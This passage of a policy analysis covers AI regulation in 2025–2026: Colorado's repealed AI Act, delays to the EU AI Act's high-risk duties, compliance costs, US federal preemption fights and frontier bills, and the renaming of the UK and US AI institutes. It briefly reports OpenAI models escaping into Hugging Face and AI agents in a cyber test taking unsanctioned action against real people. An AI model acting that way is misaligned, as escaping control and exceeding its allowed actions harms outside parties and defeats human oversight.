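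The replacement leaves existing discrimination law in place and strengthens it slightly. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But public enforcement will be limited. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra employees. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that by October, xAI's suit was still pending and enforcement was still suspended.

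### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. They wanted it to cover both the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and the high-risk duties, due in August 2026. The Commission refused any pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

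Pressure over the high-risk duties continued. According to Cooley, companies could not be sure how to comply because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and some national governments also complained. In November the Commission proposed the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman (2026) explains, so another postponement would need another law.

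The duties for uses such as hiring and lending now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028.

A rule about older systems makes the delay more important. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a high-risk system already on the market by the new date has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes substantially. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same tool for years without complying. Software developers rarely leave a product unchanged for that long, but the rule gives them a reason to avoid large changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

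The package relaxed some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that help them learn. Some simplified procedures now extend to companies with fewer than 750 employees. But the package also tightened the rules on one present harm by banning nudification apps.

The duties for general-purpose AI stayed on schedule, and the AI Office gained authority. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would supervise ChatGPT, for example, while national authorities would normally supervise a small company's hiring tool built on an OpenAI model. The Office will also receive reports of serious incidents involving the systems it supervises.

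These powers give the office that oversees frontier models more work on present harms. The Office must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to act on a system. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) calls for adequate staff and money but leaves the amounts to later budgets.

The package also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through a formal legal act. Legislators reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect, and developers can still rely on any code that officials judge adequate. This minor change is the only direct loosening of general-purpose duties that the preamble describes.

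### What compliance would cost

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance €3,000 to €7,500, together 5% to 9% of the system's price. A deployer would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The study behind the assessment contained much larger numbers. A company without a quality management system, the set of procedures that shows a manufacturer controls its products, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system could cost almost twice as much as the AI product it covered. A company with twenty products could spread the setup cost across them, at no more than €16,500 each. A medical device manufacturer would already have most of the procedures.

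The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, used these numbers to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million might pay €400,000 and lose 40% of its profits. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped write the study, objected that the €31 billion total treated all AI spending as spending on high-risk systems. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. CEPS added that the highest estimates applied only to companies that had not already taken any of the required measures.

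CEPS's criticism of the €31 billion total is convincing, but the cost could still be large for some companies. A start-up that sells one hiring tool and has no quality system could face a bill close to the high estimate. Averages hide such cases, and the companies with the largest bills have the most reason to lobby.

Later figures have not settled the dispute. In November 2025 the Commission estimated that its simplification of digital rules would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but the estimate also covered changes to data and cybersecurity law. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators called the AI Act's burden "heavier than expected" but gave no figure. They blamed delays in standards and in national governments' preparations. In Colorado, Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of its rules' costs.

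All of these estimates are forecasts. Neither Colorado's 2024 duties nor the EU's high-risk duties had ever applied, so nobody could measure what they cost or how much discrimination they prevented.

### A small employer and a frontier developer

Suppose a Denver company with 60 employees and $8 million in yearly revenue uses software it bought to screen 1,000 applicants for 40 jobs. Suppose the 2024 Act's risk programme and impact assessment would have cost it $30,000 a year. That is less than 0.4% of its revenue, but it is $750 per hire, which might be more than the software saves. The company could avoid the cost by going back to reading applications by hand.

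A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in California's SB 53, would have $1.875 million a year for compliance if it spent the same share of its revenue. That is enough for six specialists at $300,000 each. It probably employs such people already, because it needs them to test its models. It could not drop the model to avoid the rules without giving up its business.

The comparison below assumes that 5,000 Colorado employers would be in the first company's position and that ten frontier developers exist.

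| | Employers with hiring software | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of each | $8 million | $500 million |
| Yearly compliance cost of each | $30,000 | $1.875 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.375% | 0.375% |
| Number of companies | 5,000 | 10 |
| Total yearly cost | $150 million | $18.75 million |

The employers' total is eight times as high, and every legislator would have some of these employers as constituents. Frontier developers can afford better lobbyists, but they cannot bring a crowd of local business owners to a committee hearing.

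Under Colorado's replacement law, the Denver company mainly has to post a notice, send explanations to the 960 people it rejects, and reconsider some decisions. If 5% of those people asked for a human review and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 24 hours a year and cost $1,200 at $50 an hour.

The smallest employers gained less from the repeal than the debate might suggest. The 2024 Act had already exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and impact assessment if they didn't train the system on their own data. The replacement has no exemption based on size. Most of the relief therefore went to larger employers and the companies that develop the software.

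### Why the frontier duties survived

If a backlash against one kind of AI rule easily spreads to another, it probably would have done so in Europe in 2025 and 2026. Business leaders asked for a pause in both the high-risk duties and the general-purpose ones, and the Commission was looking for rules to simplify. It delayed the high-risk duties but kept the general-purpose ones, which counts against a direct spillover. But this is a single case, and other differences between the two sets of duties could explain the result.

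The number of companies affected is one of them. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators repeatedly cited small businesses to justify relief, and a frontier developer can hardly ask for relief on those grounds. The worked example suggests this would matter even if both kinds of company paid the same share of their revenue.

Timing probably mattered at least as much. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the general-purpose duties had already applied for more than three months, although the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Developers also had a finished Code of Practice to follow, so the main official reason for delaying the high-risk duties, that companies lacked standards, did not apply to the general-purpose ones.

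Frontier rules also require much that leading developers were already doing. Several had voluntarily published safety plans before SB 53 required them. Colorado's 2024 Act, by contrast, would have required thousands of employers to adopt new practices.

Colorado's legislators passed a demanding law and weakened it afterwards, whereas New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to bring it close to California's version. Comparing only what happened after the laws were signed makes frontier laws look sturdier than they are, because New York's frontier rules had already lost part of their content.

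Growing concern about security is a weaker explanation for the EU's choice. The European Commission did mention recent public attention to cybersecurity and to "AI acting outside human control" in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on the eve of enforcement. But the Commission had decided by November 2025 to leave the general-purpose duties alone, and negotiators settled the main compromises in May 2026. OpenAI did not confirm until July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the incident cannot explain why the duties survived the negotiations, though it may have made them harder to attack later.

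Frontier rules could still face a backlash in the future. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum revenue for its strictest duties. If training becomes cheaper and the compute threshold stays the same, more small companies will exceed it, and they could then make the same complaints as the makers of hiring tools. A backlash would also be more likely if a frontier law required much more than developers already do.

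### Indirect spillover

A backlash can harm frontier governance even if no law is repealed, by making politicians less willing to regulate AI at all. Polis may be the clearest example. EPIC reports that after signing Colorado's 2024 Act, he publicly supported Republican efforts to pass a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. A general moratorium would have threatened state frontier laws as well as laws on hiring. But Polis had called for a national approach when he signed the Act, so he might have supported a moratorium even without it.

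What other politicians did in 2026 does not suggest that they opposed AI rules in general. Broad bills on algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared from state legislatures, but more states passed chatbot laws and Illinois adopted a frontier law. Colorado's legislators passed a chatbot safety law in the same year they repealed the state's AI Act. They seem to have objected more to rules that burden ordinary employers than to regulating AI.

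Some legislators, however, may have looked at Colorado's experience and decided not to write a frontier bill, and a bill that was never drafted leaves no record. Researchers could ask legislators who had considered frontier bills why they dropped them, and whether Colorado came up.

A court ruling against a harm-based law could also weaken frontier laws. In its suit against Colorado, xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If a court accepted that, developers could try the same argument against frontier laws, for instance by calling a duty to publish safety plans compelled speech. The Justice Department's equal protection argument would be much harder to reuse, because frontier laws do not regulate how companies treat different races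 or sexes. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, which would make a broad ruling less likely. If so, Colorado may have protected other states' frontier laws from a damaging precedent by giving up most of its law on discrimination.

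## Have laws on present harms been traded against frontier rules, or have they protected them?

Most American AI laws are state laws, which Congress can override through preemption. A single federal law could suspend state rules on chatbots, deepfakes and frontier models together. So since 2025, people who care about only one of these subjects have had to decide whether to defend the rules on the others. Child-safety campaigners could protect frontier rules by opposing all preemption, or accept national protections for children and let Congress suspend the frontier rules.

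### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium covered nearly any law that would "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the Senate's version, states that kept regulating AI risked losing federal broadband money.

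Three groups led the opposition. Child-safety organisations wanted states to remain free to regulate chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation. State officials, including 40 attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors, objected to losing their powers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had long championed children's online safety and musicians' rights. At the end of June she agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not unduly burden AI, and campaigners feared that companies would use this condition to challenge the laws the exemption was meant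 to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators opposed preemption less strongly than that margin suggests. Days earlier, the moratorium had seemed to have a real chance of passing, and Cruz himself voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

The vote mattered a great deal for frontier rules. California and New York both enacted frontier laws within the next six months, and the moratorium would have discouraged them from passing or enforcing those laws. No state had a frontier law to defend in July 2025, but laws protecting children and musicians gave both Republicans and Democrats a reason to vote against the moratorium. This is good evidence of a groundwork effect, though the governors and attorneys general might have defeated the moratorium by themselves.

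Blackburn's reasons make the episode look less like an alliance. She said at the time that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She was setting a condition for preemption, and a year later the White House offered to meet it.

### The executive order of December 2025

That November, Republicans in Congress revived the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that attempt also failed, President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws in December.

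A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so this order relied mainly on threats. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome" and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to give false results.

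The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave states free to regulate child safety and data centres. This exemption applied only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, but states could reasonably conclude that such a suit was unlikely.

Babwah Brennen suggests that the order may have steered states towards the exempt subjects. Some of the evidence fits this, since chatbot laws spread much faster than frontier laws in 2026. The number of states that had legislated on AI by 1 July also fell, from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026.

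Other figures count against a strong effect. States passed 28 data centre laws in the first half of 2026 and 27 in the same period of 2025, so exempting that subject hardly changed the total, although the newer laws restricted data centres more. The threat to broadband money had no obvious effect either. If it had worked, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States that had passed one by July did stand to receive less on average, $742 million against $921 million for the others, but only because California had not yet acted. Babwah Brennen calculated that once California passed an AI law, as it was widely expected to, the averages would be $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for those without.

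Even if the order did steer states toward chatbot laws, those laws may not have displaced frontier laws. Without the exemption, legislators would have had no AI subject they could regulate without risking a lawsuit, and they might have passed fewer AI laws of every kind. The threat of lawsuits gave them a stronger reason to avoid frontier bills than the chance to pass a chatbot bill did.

### Child safety in exchange for preemption

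In June 2026 the White House tried to negotiate a direct trade with senators, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Axios. The package would block state AI regulation for three years and pass three measures that their supporters had long wanted. Blackburn led the work on the text.

The first measure was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version would give social media companies a "duty of care", a legal responsibility to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, compulsive use and depression. The second, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a property right in their voice and likeness, which they could use against deepfakes. The third would require websites to check users' ages.

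This package is the clearest example of how politicians could offer laws on present harms in exchange for weaker frontier rules. Children's groups and performers would have gained national laws, and AI companies would have gained three years without many of the state rules they disliked. Supporters of frontier rules would have gained nothing, because none of the three measures addresses catastrophic risk. If the package had covered frontier laws and Congress had passed it that summer, California could not have enforced SB 53 again until mid-2029.

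How much the states would have lost is less certain. Stan describes a block on state AI regulation in general, but Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) says the package would preempt state AI laws only in some subject areas. Frontier laws would have been an obvious target either way, because the Trump administration had consistently opposed them.

The package had not become law by early December 2026. It was already in trouble by the end of June, mainly because the two chambers disagreed about child safety. House committee leaders had their own version of KOSA, which replaced the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms. Blackburn refused to accept a bill without the duty of care. Free-speech advocates objected to the duty because platforms might remove lawful posts to avoid liability. Cruz, whose committee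 had to consider Blackburn's bill first, had not set a date.

The House package also weakened the case for a trade. It included rules on AI chatbots and let states pass stricter laws, so members who wanted a national child-safety law could vote for one without giving up state AI laws. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Senate's KOSA, opposed the House bill as too weak, but he also wanted to stop the White House from "forming an alliance with Big Tech".

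It is unclear whether the talks formally ended or lapsed. The trade failed, so it displaced no laws, but the attempt still put state frontier laws at risk. Suppose preemption had a 5% chance of passing that year by itself and a 20% chance with the child-safety measures attached. The measures would then have made the loss of those laws four times as likely. These numbers are invented, but the White House is unlikely to have offered the measures unless it expected them to win votes.

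### The Great American AI Act

In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different exchange in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but it would have replaced the state frontier laws with federal ones.

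The federal duties closely followed California's but added licensed outside auditors, who would have checked large frontier developers every six months. The sponsors argued in an op-ed that safety should not vary by state, since companies build advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal frontier framework anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Bullock thinks federal rules could achieve much more than state ones because the Commerce Department can write and enforce detailed regulations. California can't require xAI to publish more than the brief, general safety plan it has offered. Illinois requires audits but lets each developer choose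 and pay its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

Bullock objected that the draft took away more state law than it replaced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that said the state frontier laws would be "federalized". The document said the draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Courts might have read the vague phrase "specifically regulating" to cover still more. Bullock thought most AI safety groups and child-safety advocates would have supported the draft, or at least stopped opposing it, if it had clearly replaced only the frontier laws.

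Most chatbot laws would have survived, because the draft exempted rules on what companies do after they deploy a model. A state could still have required a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human. But the draft defined development to include testing a model against safety thresholds before release. A court might therefore have ruled that the pre-release risk assessments California was considering for chatbots regulated development and so weren't exempt. Chatbot rules of this kind are the most likely to become a basis for frontier governance.

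AI safety groups used laws on present harms to argue against the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but said that state laws already did far more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI safety group, called preemption a "generational mistake" and described state legislators as defenders of families. The draft left most child-safety laws alone, so these arguments were partly tactical. Carson and Steinhauser evidently thought appealing to families would persuade more people than defending safety plans.

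The draft offered federal frontier rules in exchange for preempting state frontier rules, and both AI safety groups and people concerned about present harms opposed the preemption. It therefore does not show laws on present harms crowding out frontier rules.

### From the FRONTIER Act to the December bills

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier parts of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. They had narrowed the preemption to cover only state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill would still have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it expressly spared state laws that protect minors. It also gave the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a dangerous model.

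Several AI safety organisations were much happier with this version. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A bill's sponsor will tend to collect praise, but some of the people quoted still had reservations. One group wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise developers might have faced no frontier rules for a time, or for much longer if a court had struck down the federal duties.

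The FRONTIER Act did not get far before the elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If no AI bill reached the floor, bills on present harms can't have taken the FRONTIER Act's place there, though they could still have used up committee time.

In October the press obtained a weaker draft frontier bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. A weak frontier law could therefore crowd out a strong one, perhaps more easily than a chatbot law could, because the weak and strong frontier laws would be presented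 as solving the same problem.

Congress had three serious frontier bills by early December, and none of them would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the two earlier versions of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal.

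| Bill | Stage | Distinctive federal rules | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors | Suspends them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | Introduced in July | Similar duties and emergency power to suspend models | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports |
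| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's version, without Obernolte | Independent evaluations but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's bill, 3 December | Government approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and liability | Leaves stronger laws in place |

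The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. Its greatest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

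Laws on present harms were only one reason sponsors gave up preemption. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House in April, and in July it became public that OpenAI's models had escaped into Hugging Face. Both events made it harder to argue that states were regulating an imaginary danger. Obernolte, the sponsor most committed to preemption, was also no longer formally attached to the FRONTIER Act.

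### How firm is the alliance?

A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders is the best evidence that groups working on present harms will defend frontier rules (ARI, 2026). ARI signed it with other AI safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, and with organisations better known for other causes, such as Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. They asked for binding government standards for advanced AI, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further.

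The letter treats these frontier rules as the minimum that Congress should pass. It lists further chatbot protections for children among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". If rules on present harms crowded out frontier rules, one would instead expect child-safety groups to ask for chatbot rules first and treat frontier rules as optional.

Eight weeks before Common Sense Media signed, the first FRONTIER Act had spared laws that protect minors. If the group had opposed preemption only to save those laws, it would have had much less reason to sign. It may have expected Congress to need the states again when a new danger to children appeared, or the summer's incidents may have convinced it that frontier models were dangerous.

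But signing a letter requires little of an organisation. A harder test would be a bill that gave child-safety groups the full duty of care they wanted in exchange for suspending state frontier laws. The White House package came close to offering this trade, but it stalled before most groups and senators had to choose.

Some legislators work on both kinds of law. Sen. Adam Schiff announced a bill on children and chatbots in June (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026), less than six months before he introduced the MONITOR Act. Blumenthal, who co-sponsored KOSA, pressed Senate leaders in September to hold a vote on an AI bill he had written with the Republican Josh Hawley (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). These examples suggest that working on one kind of bill does not stop a senator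 from working on the other, but they don't show that the first bill led to the second.

The design of a preemption proposal seems to affect whether laws on present harms protect frontier rules or are traded against them. The 2025 moratorium threatened nearly every state AI law, so people who cared about children, music or frontier models had the same reason to oppose it. Exemptions and concessions divide these groups. The December order encouraged child-safety campaigners to think their laws were safe, and the June package offered them better laws. Blackburn helped defeat the first proposal and then led work on the trade, apparently without changing her aims.

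### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take control in January 2027, which makes a repeat of the 2025 moratorium unlikely. Its backers had put it in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, which Republicans will no longer have.

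Passing a frontier law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than they have. Republicans could therefore still ask for preemption in return for their votes. Democrats could also accept weaker frontier rules to win a child-safety law, which would be easier to explain to voters.

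In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question asked about both subjects together, so some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs rather than dangerous models. New members of Congress can reasonably claim a mandate to act on AI, but they can't tell from the poll which kind of law to pass first.

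The order may depend partly on which committees handle the bills. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, did not rule out a special committee on AI. Some members due to lead existing committees have since lobbied against it to protect their own powers. A special committee could give frontier bills their own hearing time, whereas existing committees would have to fit them in alongside bills on chatbots, privacy and social media.

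The elections may have a faster effect in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. All three states with full frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, so more states are now likely to consider one. They can pass these laws without waiting for Congress, unless it passes preemption after all.

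## Why have government AI institutes moved between societal harms and security risks?

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. His example was Britain's early laws to protect children in textile mills, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

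Since 2023 several governments have set up AI institutes to provide that expertise. The institutes test advanced models, sometimes before release, study ways to make them safer and advise ministers, but most aren't regulators. They have few experts, so studying one more risk can mean taking researchers away from another. By February 2024 the British institute had hired 23 technical researchers and was testing models in four areas, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). An equal split would have put fewer than six researchers on each area, and a new team of five would have taken up more than a fifth of the researchers.

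### Britain's broad remit

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it four initial priorities for testing:

- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, such as expertise in biology or cyberattacks
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological harm
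- the strength of the safeguards that developers put on their models
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself

When the UK government launched its AI institute, it promised that the institute would explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute could not block a model's release and did not aim to certify any system as safe.

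The early institute gave societal impacts a senior place. Its chair, Hogarth, announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead this work as one of three research directors. The institute had named Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for work on algorithmic bias, as a research director the previous October, but she did not stay in the role. Hogarth said this was partly because she wanted to concentrate on other projects.

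### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on the most serious risks from the technology. In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

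Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and Hogarth also said that security had been the focus from the start. That may be true of the researchers' work, but the founding documents listed bias and discrimination among the first subjects for testing.

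"Security" covered some present harms as well as catastrophic risk. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle's change therefore kept crime in the institute's programme but left out discrimination.

Some reports overstated the scope of the exclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would also stop focusing on the spread of disinformation. The press release did not mention disinformation, and that September the institute published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters.

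### What the institute worked on afterwards

The AI Security Institute's blog allows a rough comparison of the institute's work before and after the renaming. It lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the change and 72 from then until late October 2026. The table categorizes the posts based on their titles and summaries. The first row includes research on what people use AI for, which Hogarth had counted as a societal impact, but excludes announcements of partnerships with companies.

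| Subject | Before the renaming (25 posts) | After the renaming (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on users and society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Fraud, child abuse imagery and similar crimes | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, work on societal effects did not shrink. The later posts cover subjects such as political persuasion, chatbot flattery and workers' productivity. Bias appears in neither column, which fits Kyle's claim that little would change. However, the titles and summaries might not mention bias tests inside longer reports, and a post about a year-long study counts the same as one about a new partnership.

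The most recent posts look different. In June 2026 the institute published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. None of the next 18 posts was about users or society. If each post had an 11% chance of being on those subjects, a run this long would occur about one time in eight:

(1 − 0.11)^18 ≈ 0.12

The gap could therefore be chance. The institute also had an urgent problem in those months, because AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Investigating this and making its tests more secure may have taken engineers away from other research.

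The AI Security Institute has continued its work on societal harms. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, describes a Societal Impacts team that studies crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and manipulation. The institute has also offered grants for research on emotional dependence, including dependence on AI companions. The American chatbot laws address a similar subject, but the institute studies the problem and does not enforce rules about it.

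Shares of staff are also misleading because the institute has grown. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its description of its organisation. Suppose a quarter of its 23 researchers in early 2024, about six people, worked on societal impacts. If that share had since halved, 12 or 13 of 100 technical staff would still work on societal impacts, about twice as many as before.

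In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million to test AI systems and develop technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this under security, along with £165 million for defence against biological threats. The same package included £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, so ministers were still funding work on societal effects.

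The institute's most prominent advice now concerns loss of control. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, including the possibility that AI will soon improve itself with little human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute judged current safety methods to have "significant limitations" and said nobody could reliably prove they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on AI safety while Britain chairs it in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) tasks the institute with publishing proposed international standards beforehand.

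### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing, which NIST describes in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In late 2024, it and the British institute jointly tested one model from each company before its release.

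President Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the institute's future in doubt, and by February its supporters feared deep staff cuts. In March, NIST changed its agreement with outside scientists who work with the institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, which republishes a *WIRED* report, describes three changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected. It stopped asking for tools that could help against deepfakes by labeling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. It also asked scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' outputs (Smith, 2025).

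NIST deleted safety along with fairness, and ideological bias is itself a societal concern, though conservatives raise it more often than civil rights groups do. The change was therefore not simply a move from societal harms to catastrophic risk.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

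The centre kept much of the institute's role. It stayed inside NIST and became the main government contact for companies that want their models tested, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the centre's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The centre would also look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already measure. Loss of control, which was harder to demonstrate in mid-2025, wasn't among the examples.

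People who followed the institute closely disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of its "core mission" under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The centre's work since then partly supports both views. In July 2026, the centre and the British institute jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American ones. The old institute could have run that evaluation too, but the choice of subject suits the new instructions on cybersecurity and foreign AI.

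### Should a testing institute study bias?

Critics thought both governments were abandoning people whom AI already harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was "deeply concerned" about the change in Britain (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called it "disappointing" (UKTN, 2025). The AI Now Institute objected to the closer partnership with the military, arguing that security weaknesses in frontier models make the models themselves a danger in defence work.

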